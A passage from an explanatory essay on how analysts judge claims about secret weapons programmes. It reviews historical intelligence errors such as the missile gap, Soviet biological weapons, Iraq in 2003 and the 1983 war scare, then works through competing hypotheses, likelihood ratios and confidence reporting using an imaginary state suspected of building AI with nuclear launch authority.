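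Documents can also reveal plans that no one has denied. The Intercept (2025) obtained a US Special Operations Command wish list that included machine-learning software to spread propaganda overseas and "suppress dissenting arguments". The command hoped to buy the listed items within five to seven years. The list is evidence that the command intended to acquire such software, but not that the software exists.

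Biddle fairly objects that the AI industry spent September 2026 debating imaginary catastrophes while neglecting a dangerous incident that had actually happened. Someone who learns to spot inflated headlines can easily neglect it too, by noticing that "almost started a war" came from one source and forgetting that four sources described the plan to intercept the ship.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, offered British newspapers his account of a secret weapons plant there and photographs he had taken inside. Israel had said publicly in 1960 that the Dimona reactor was for peaceful purposes. The *Sunday Mirror* ran an article on 28 September that treated the story as a possible hoax. The *Sunday Times* had nuclear scientists question Vanunu and study his photographs before it published his account on 5 October. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped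 him in Rome, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel is unlikely to have sought that punishment if he had invented the whole story.

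## Past judgements about secret programmes that proved wrong

Intelligence agencies have badly misjudged secret programmes despite having much better sources than newspapers. Outsiders can now use declassified files, defectors' accounts and inspections to compare what a government said and what its rivals concluded with what existed. In the cases below, the United States believed that the Soviet Union had missiles it had not built and that Iraq had weapons it had already destroyed, and it underestimated a huge Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet intelligence spent years looking for signs of an American nuclear attack that nobody was planning. Historians study these cases because the judgements were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such judgements fail.

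### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev then exaggerated Soviet missile production, bragging that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", as Greg Thielmann recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. When Khrushchev's son asked why, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

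In November 1958 Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had "set up" ICBM production, in January that it had "organized" serial production, and in February that it had "mastered" it. American analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service thought the changes in wording suggested progress to higher stages (*Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability*, 1959). Translation also made the claim sound bigger. A Soviet professor visiting the United States explained that "serial" production came between building prototypes and mass production, but official Soviet translators soon changed "serial" to "volume", and an American estimate quoted Khrushchev as saying "mass". Parkinson and Potter's CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), reports that a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted mass production as a fact.

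The analysts also had some better evidence. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel correctly concluded that the Soviet effort was "deliberate" rather than a crash programme. But it assumed, like almost everyone else, that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing in large numbers. In fact Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few, because the missile was enormous and couldn't store its fuel for long.

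The table compares the joint estimate that US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established. Both sets of figures come from Parkinson and Potter.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

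Six months later, the agencies still could not identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, their August 1960 estimate, since published by the State Department, acknowledged this but still gave three projections for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers. The agencies admitted relying partly on "argument and analysis deduced from more general considerations", such as what Soviet planners would probably want. The Air Force preferred 700, while the Army and Navy preferred 200. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from a bigger threat. Senator John F. Kennedy, then running for president, also used the Air Force's numbers.

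The evidence that disproved the missile gap came from photographs and a spy. In August 1960 an American CORONA satellite returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By the summer, better photographs showed new missile bases under construction. The agencies' next estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), completed in September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was correct.

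Bird and Bird describe the problem as proving a negative, and argue that only coverage of every potential site would have been proof. The agencies reached their judgement with less, estimating that they had good coverage of a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If 140 launchers had existed in groups of eight, the typical number at the new bases, there would have been about 17 bases. If the satellites had an even chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 17 would have been about 1 in 130,000. The Soviets might have chosen places that were hard to photograph, so the real chance was higher. The coverage was therefore enough to rule out a large force, but not a few hidden launchers.

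The September estimate also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. An analyst who learned only that Khrushchev was bluffing would have missed these launchers.

### Soviet biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union decided to do the opposite at about the same time, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning these weapons, but the treaty had no system of inspections. A year later the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports nearly 50 institutes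 and production plants working under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities.

Outsiders got a clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, close to a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American analysts reacted. In October 1979 the CIA thought it had too little evidence to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory. By 1980 they had concluded that the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air.

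The CIA also asked for a second opinion from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He doubted the agency's sources, which were mostly second-hand. After Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, he called the tainted-meat story "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported it. He had good grounds to distrust the American accusations, because the US government had also accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain", and investigations he took part in found that charge unsubstantiated. The agencies that were wrong about yellow rain were nonetheless right about Sverdlovsk, so their general reputation was a poor guide to either case.

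In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet officials kept denying it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published their internal papers. When the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, the defence minister objected that this would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had such weapons. Talking points prepared for foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's August 1990 meeting with the US secretary of state included "We have no biological weapons". Officials also misled one another. A Politburo member's letter to Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme was so selective that Hoffman counts it among the lies.

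President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and let Meselson's team visit Sverdlovsk. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The team also mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson changed his mind because of evidence that Moscow had withheld for 13 years.

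Throughout the 1980s, American officials accused Moscow of running a large biological weapons programme, and Wampler and Blanton conclude that even these accusations understated it. Zilinskas explains that Soviet papers on the programme remain secret and that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the scientists made than about how the generals meant to use it. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the work was purely defensive.

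Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Nixon had told the truth about ending the American biological weapons programme, but many of them apparently didn't believe him. In the late 1960s the United States had also fed the Soviets false hints of a secret American programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call this deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped.

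### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

By 2002 American analysts had good reasons to distrust Saddam Hussein. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear programme much further along than US intelligence had thought, and the analysts didn't want to underestimate Iraq again. Iraq also concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995 and repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998.

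In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. These judgements relied heavily on two pieces of evidence. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question.

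Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that denied having banned weapons. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main report in autumn 2004. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. Searchers found only some old chemical munitions. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to make such weapons again once international sanctions ended, but it found no formal written plan for doing so. He had deliberately left it unclear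 whether Iraq had them, chiefly to deter Iran.

Evasiveness was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government hiding weapons would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time, and that a government like Saddam's, with no weapons but a hostile neighbour, would do so 60% of the time. An analyst who already thought Iraq was 70% likely to have weapons should then have raised that estimate to about 79%, leaving roughly a one in five chance that it had none.

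In March 2005 the Robb–Silberman commission, appointed by the president, reported that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had come close to demanding proof that Iraq was unarmed, and had built new assessments on older ones without carrying over the doubts. The president's daily briefings repeated the same few sources under dramatic headlines, which gave the impression of many independent reports, a form of circular reporting. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians used those judgements.

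### Operation RYAN and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear attack. KGB officers in Western capitals had to report on things like lights burning late in defence ministries, the movements of senior officials and blood drives. Much of what outsiders know comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence.

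The KGB also built a computer model, which the blog post *WarGames for real* (2021) describes as an attempt to predict when an attack was most likely. According to a secret American review of 1990, the model used about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. By 1984 the result had fallen to 45%, close to the 40% at which the KGB thought the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior. The model compared national strength, so a low score couldn't show that anyone in Washington had decided to attack. For the same reason, it's hard to accept the blog post's claim that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that lasted only days, triggered the model's forecast.

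Able Archer was an exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists some of the Soviet reactions described in the 1990 review, including higher alert levels and suspended flights. The alert ended when the exercise did. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified files, has released NATO and US Air Force records of the exercise. No document made public so far shows that the exercise was cover for a planned attack.

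In 1984, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that the talk of one was largely propaganda. Ronald Reagan was less sure, and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (quoted by the National Security Archive). The 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board sided with Reagan. It criticised the earlier estimates as too confident and concluded that the United States may have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the review after a 12-year fight, considers it proof that the scare was real.

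Historians still disagree about the scare. One critic called the literature on it "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that the Soviet side watched Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise, and that RYAN was far from a working system in 1983. But the National Security Archive (2018) has published a secret speech that Yuri Andropov gave as head of the KGB, warning of a real risk of war. The Archive says that Soviet leaders and officers feared a first strike "to varying degrees". That seems about right. Andropov had no reason to fake fear in front of the KGB's own staff, so some of it was probably genuine, but that doesn't mean anyone was close to ordering an attack.

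### Recurring errors

The Air Force went on treating Soviet behaviour as evidence of Soviet weapons even after the satellites had found little. In a dissent to the September 1961 estimate, its intelligence chief put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a leader who is bluffing also has to act aggressively. If the Soviet fear behind RYAN was genuine, American analysts made the opposite mistake in 1984 by discounting a sincere warning because they had heard so much Soviet propaganda.

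Boasts are sometimes accurate. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. Soviet scientists had by then been working on bacterial weapons for about ten years. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin considered the remark a gross indiscretion, because it wanted people to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. Voroshilov's boast was more believable than Khrushchev's because it undermined Soviet policy, while Khrushchev's served it.

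Misreading a lack of evidence caused as much trouble as misreading what people said. The Army's intelligence chief complained in 1960 that his colleagues had rejected negative evidence about Soviet missiles as insufficient, and he was right. But an American professor living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 saw nothing unusual, and this strengthened Meselson's mistaken doubts about an anthrax leak. Seeing no missiles was informative because a big missile force is very hard to hide. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, as well as many factories. Meselson later estimated that the Sverdlovsk leak may have involved less than a gram of spores, though other experts think it was pounds. A foreigner could easily have lived in the city without noticing either amount.

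Analysts also looked mainly for the signs they expected. Before the Iraq war, they saw increasing activity in satellite pictures of suspected chemical weapons sites. The Robb–Silberman commission found that the United States had started photographing those sites more often, which accounted for part of the apparent increase. Analysts also treated a certain type of tanker truck at the sites as a sign of chemical weapons, although Iraq used such trucks for other purposes.

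RYAN had this fault built into it. Moscow gave its officers a list of signs of war to look for. Gordievsky recalled that they sent alarming reports they didn't believe, because headquarters had asked for them. Suppose the list had 50 signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing in a peaceful month. Five would appear in an average month, and a month with none would occur about once in 16 years. Moscow could have corrected for this by counting how often the signs appeared when nothing was wrong, or by asking for signs that NATO was not preparing for war.

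### Missiles that can be counted and software that can't

The missile gap is the most encouraging of these cases, because better intelligence collection settled the question within about a year. But missiles are unusually easy to monitor by satellite. According to the September 1961 estimate, even a simple ICBM base took about two years to build, so a photograph stayed useful for months. A programmer can change a warning system's recommendations in an afternoon, and, as with Perimeter, no photograph would show the rules the system follows.

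Some parts of an automated launch system would still be physical. The software would need data from sensors and a connection to the forces, and a careful military would test it and train people to work with it. Each of these could leave traces in contracts, exercises or the memories of staff. But a state with modern warning and communications networks would already have most of the equipment for ordinary reasons. Inlow could say what a missile force must look like from above, but nobody can yet say what observable signs a decision rule must produce.

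Biological weapons are a closer comparison because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment, just as the same software can advise an officer or replace one. When British and American experts visited the Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they left more suspicious than before, but Moscow went on denying the programme. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik had already told them more than they could learn from inspecting the buildings. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did leave a pattern of deaths that investigators could map 13 years later, but faulty launch software that never fires a weapon may leave no evidence outside the command post.

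RYAN's computer model was secret nuclear software, though it informed leaders rather than launching weapons. The West learned about it from people and documents, and much of that knowledge depended on one KGB officer in London who had changed sides.

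## How analysts combine the evidence, with a worked example

American analysts had plenty of information about Iraq in 2002, but many of their mistakes came from how they combined it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) says that Congress responded to these mistakes and to the attacks of September 2001 by requiring structured techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning from evidence.

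An outsider with only public material can work in much the same order. They restate the claim in a form that could be proved false, list other explanations for the evidence, and work out what evidence to expect if each were true. Then they weigh the evidence they have found, and report how probable the claim is separately from how good the evidence is.

### A claim that could be false

"AI will control the missiles" is almost impossible to disprove, since people can count any software near a missile as AI and any influence as control. A better version is "State X has a funded programme to build software that learns from data and can release nuclear weapons without a new order from a person." State X and all the numbers about it below are imaginary.

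A copy of Perimeter wouldn't qualify under the new wording, because its if-then checks involve no learning and its duty officers decide whether to launch. Software that only warns of an attack wouldn't qualify either, because it doesn't release weapons. A professor's article is excluded because it has no programme behind it, and a forecast about 2035 is excluded because it doesn't show what State X is funding now.

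The analyst only needs to be able to describe what would show the claim to be false, such as a complete set of requirements under which a person must approve every launch. The claim can still be hard to check. In 1985 no outsider could have found out whether Perimeter had a crew, although the question had a definite answer.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a general in State X says in a speech that AI will transform nuclear command. He may be describing a launch system, but he could also be describing decision support, bluffing for his government, or giving his own view of the future.

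Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method for this kind of problem and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, because it can't help in choosing between them. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks whether that conclusion depends on one or two items, and lists future events that would change it.

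For State X, the grid might look like this:

| Evidence | Launch authority | Decision support | Bluff, with nothing being built | General's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general praises AI in nuclear command | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The government promises human control | Fits, since it would promise this anyway | Fits | Conflicts, since it weakens the threat | Fits |
| The ministry buys AI to merge early-warning data | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
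| A search finds no contract for launch software | Fits, if the work is secret | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The speech and the search that found nothing are consistent with every hypothesis, so under Heuer's method they are set aside because they don't help to choose between them. The other two items both count against the hypothesis that the statement was a bluff, and one also counts against the hypothesis that the general was giving a personal opinion. None of the evidence counts against launch authority or decision support, so those two hypotheses tie for first place.

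That tie should bother anyone who thinks decision support is far more common. The hypothesis of a well-hidden programme conflicts with almost no public evidence, so a method that counts only conflicts will nearly always rank it highly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list a related objection, that the method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

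Mandel and colleagues also object to ignoring the evidence for a hypothesis. In their example, four items strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. A second has almost no support, but the evidence against it is milder, so it ranks higher under Heuer's rule. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, criticises Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson for teaching psychological "tricks" without explaining what makes an inference sound.

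### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory provides a way to include both prior plausibility and supporting evidence. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19.

People have long argued about whether a one-off event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the answer depends on which reference class, or group of similar cases, the analyst chooses. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no good public evidence that any of them has built a machine that launches its weapons with nobody involved. Laplace's rule of succession, an old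 formula for such cases, adds one to the number of hits (here zero) and two to the number of cases (nine), which gives 1 in 11, or about 9%. The claim about State X is narrower because it also requires learning software, so priors of 5% and 1% are both defensible.

If the general's speech is twice as likely when State X has a launch programme as when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The speech then raises the odds of a programme from 1:19 to 2:19, or the probability from 5% to about 9.5%.

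The ratio of 2 depends on what the states without a launch programme are doing. Suppose a general would give such a speech in 60% of states with a launch programme, 60% of those with only decision support and 15% of those with neither. If a third of the states without a launch programme have decision support, the average for that group is 30%, so the ratio is 60/30 = 2. But the ratio is 1 when states with a launch programme are compared only with those that have decision support. If the analyst already knew that State X was building decision support, the speech shouldn't change the probability of a launch programme.

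If ten newspapers report the speech, an analyst who treats them as ten independent items multiplies the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024, and arrives at about 98% instead of 9.5%. This is circular reporting, because the repeated reports add no new evidence about State X. Reports that only repeat the speech should each have a ratio of 1.

A contract notice could justify a much larger change in the estimate. Suppose the defence ministry asks for software that would issue launch orders if a command post stops responding. A state with a launch programme might let such a notice become public 10% of the time. A state without one might publish it 1% of the time, perhaps because it wants a training simulator and describes it badly. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which, combined with the speech, raises the probability of a launch programme to about 51%.

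Analysts can multiply the two ratios only if the speech doesn't make the notice more likely. If officials in State X started putting AI into every purchase request to please the general, the notice would be weaker evidence, and the analyst should use a lower ratio for it.

Suppose instead that after the speech the analyst searches for procurement notices and finds none. If such a search would find nothing 70% of the time if a programme exists and 98% of the time if none does, the likelihood ratio is about 0.71. The probability of a programme falls from 9.5% to about 7%.

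The analyst can also use these numbers to work out what to expect before searching. A search has a 30% chance of finding something if there is a programme and a 2% chance if there isn't, so an average find has a likelihood ratio of 15. Starting from a 9.5% probability of a programme, the analyst has about a 95% chance of finding nothing, which lowers the probability to 7%, and about a 5% chance of finding something, which raises it to around 61% on average. Most searches should therefore be slightly reassuring, and an analyst who feels more alarmed after each one is probably making a mistake.

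### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The table repeats the calculation with other priors and other ratios for the notice. The speech always has a ratio of 2.

| Evidence | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Speech, then an empty search | 1.4% | 7% | 26% |
| Speech and a notice with ratio 3 | 6% | 24% | 60% |
| Speech and a notice with ratio 10 | 17% | 51% | 83% |
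| Speech and a notice with ratio 30 | 38% | 76% | 94% |
| Ten copies of the speech, wrongly counted as independent | 91% | 98% | 99.6% |

With the same speech and notice, the probability could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. An analyst who reports only the middle figure of 51% leaves out most of what the reader needs to know. The bottom row varies least because the counting error is large enough to outweigh any of the priors, so an answer that barely changes with the prior isn't necessarily a good one.

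The arithmetic can't show which prior is right, but it can show where analysts disagree. Two analysts at 17% and 83% may agree completely about the notice and differ only on how common such programmes are. More procurement data on State X wouldn't resolve that quickly. Moving the sceptic from 1% to 95% would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Speeches and ambiguous notices are too weak to reach that, but an authentic written requirement for automatic launch might be strong enough.

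### Reporting probability and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce that estimate, later wrote in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the same words what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

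US agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the words for probability have fixed ranges:

| Probability | Permitted terms | Results for State X with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote | |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | Speech (9.5%); speech, then an empty search (7%) |
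| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable | |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | Speech and notice (51%) |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable | |
| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable | |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain | Ten copies counted as independent (98%) |

The probability bands in ICD 203 are too wide to show small changes. The empty search lowered the estimate by about a quarter, but the estimates before and after it are both "very unlikely". Outside analysts don't have to follow ICD 203 and can give the number as well.

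Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who has examined the coin can say so with high confidence. The 51% for State X is almost the same, but it depends on one notice and a guessed prior, so confidence in it should be low. Under ICD 203, confidence can reflect the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

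A statement of confidence is not much use unless analysts give their reasons for it. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it, according to research from the National Intelligence University. Under the first version of ICD 203, in 2007, analysts had to explain the basis for their confidence.

ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They must say what would follow if a crucial assumption proved wrong and, where appropriate, which future signs would change their minds. After the speech and the empty search, a report on State X could read:

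> State X is very unlikely (about 7%) to be building AI with launch authority. Our confidence is low because our only evidence is one ambiguous speech, and our search would probably have missed a secret programme. We assume such programmes are rare; if one state in five had one, our estimate would be about 26%. A written requirement or testimony from someone who worked on the system would change our judgement.

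### Secrecy, deception and forged sources

As with the Chinese procurement notices, finding nothing is only weak evidence against a well-hidden programme. But it can't be evidence *for* one, however secret, because a state with a programme is at least as likely to leave traces as a state without one.

A sudden silence in published research is sometimes evidence of a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The silence was informative because scientists had published many papers on fission until shortly before. If State X had published papers on automated early warning for years and then abruptly stopped, an analyst should take notice.

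Deliberate deception also changes the ratios. If State X gains by sounding alarming, the ratio for a speech should fall towards 1. State X could also plant a contract notice. Analysts should ask whether the suspected deceiver controlled the channel the evidence came through, and what else it would have had to fake. Inventing suppliers, payments and several years of consistent staffing is much harder than planting one web page.

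The risk of forgery weakens the rarest and most impressive evidence most, because it limits how high a document's ratio can be, however damning the document looks. The contract notice had a 10% chance of appearing with a programme and a 1% chance without. If there is also a 1% chance, in either case, that someone has forged such a notice, the ratio falls from 10 to roughly 11/2, or 5.5, and the result drops from 51% to 37%. With a 5% chance of forgery, the ratio is 2.5 and the result is 21%.

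AI makes that risk worse because in seconds it can produce a notice with the right layout, official phrases and a plausible unit number. A chatbot that an analyst uses to search or translate may also invent a document without anyone intending to deceive, much as a chatbot produced the false finding about the Chinese ship. Analysts should therefore open the original of anything a model finds for them.

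Human rights investigators have worked on these problems for years because they need online evidence that courts will accept. The Berkeley Protocol, which the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published in 2020, gives rules for collecting, preserving and verifying such evidence.

Investigators save the whole page, its address, source code and any attached files, and record who captured it and when. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. They keep an untouched original and work on a copy. This matters for State X's contract notice because the ministry may delete the page within hours.

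A hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since it was captured, so the file could still be a forgery. Under the protocol, investigators therefore examine the source, the file and the content. For the notice, an analyst would check whether it came from the ministry's real purchasing site, whether its reference number fits the sequence, and whether the buyer and the named supplier exist. The analyst would also look for any independent captures of the page in other archives. If the notice passes these checks, the analyst can lower the chance of forgery in the calculation, so half an hour spent on them could be more useful than reading another ten articles about the notice.

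### Trials of these techniques

Intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques long before anyone had tested them properly. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half were trained in Heuer's method for half a day and then used it, while the others worked however they liked.

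All 50 analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and had 12 clues, such as his age and languages. The right answer was the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 analysts using Heuer's method chose it, compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer.

Heuer's method also seems to have made analysts neglect the prior. Only 3 of the 25 who used it took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. Dhami and colleagues found that the trained analysts often departed from their instructions, and only five relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis. The trial therefore tested the method as analysts use it in practice, which is probably what matters to an agency.

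Mandel and colleagues scored the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The average error was 0.26 with the method and 0.21 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored every clue and answered 25% for each tribe would have had a smaller error than either group, about 0.135. Part of the analysts' error arose because their four probabilities added up to far more than 100%.

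Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which clues were useful, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

A simple statistical correction worked better than the training. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged all 50 analysts' answers, the error fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount, so a large part of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for the random numbers.

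Real intelligence work isn't much like a puzzle with exact percentages, so *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence, including informants of varying reliability. In the study, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Heuer's method still had no advantage. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Martha Whitesmith in which the method reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) nor the effect of the order in which information arrives.

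Another of their findings applies directly to the ten newspapers. In an earlier experiment, users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so more when the overlap was more obvious. The grid may encourage this because every item gets its own row.

The calculation used for State X hasn't done well in trials either. That same experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), compared Heuer's method with one based on Bayes's theorem, which is another form of the rule for updating odds. Neither made people more accurate. Mandel (2015) found more encouraging evidence in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*. After brief instruction, 43 analysts gave probabilities that were more consistent with one another and followed Bayes's theorem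 more closely. But he tested them immediately after the lesson, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

Newer work casts doubt on whether analysts needed a remedy for confirmation bias. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they used evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

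A separate test with 161 university students and staff compared two layouts of the grid. With Heuer's layout, 62% gave the answer that suggested they had looked only at supporting evidence. With the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top, 39% did. It would be good to repeat the test with working analysts, but swapping the rows and columns takes no extra work.

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023), however, a structured technique for defining the question helped people notice important information in a surveillance task and improved their accuracy. Because the technique was for defining the question, the result doesn't support Heuer's method. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that even if structured techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review, and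 he thinks the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. The record is a real benefit, and the reduced risk is plausible, though the trials of Heuer's method give it little support.

Other researchers draw on forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should align forecasting methods more closely with structured techniques. Mellers and colleagues recommend choosing better forecasters, improving their estimates statistically and allowing finer distinctions between probabilities.

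For a claim like the one about State X, a sensible compromise would be to use the grid to list explanations and find useful evidence, but not to choose the most likely explanation. Three or more people could then estimate the prior and the ratios without seeing each other's numbers, and average the results. Nobody has tested this exact combination on secret weapons programmes, and testing it would be hard because the true answers may stay secret for decades.

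### False alarms and missed programmes

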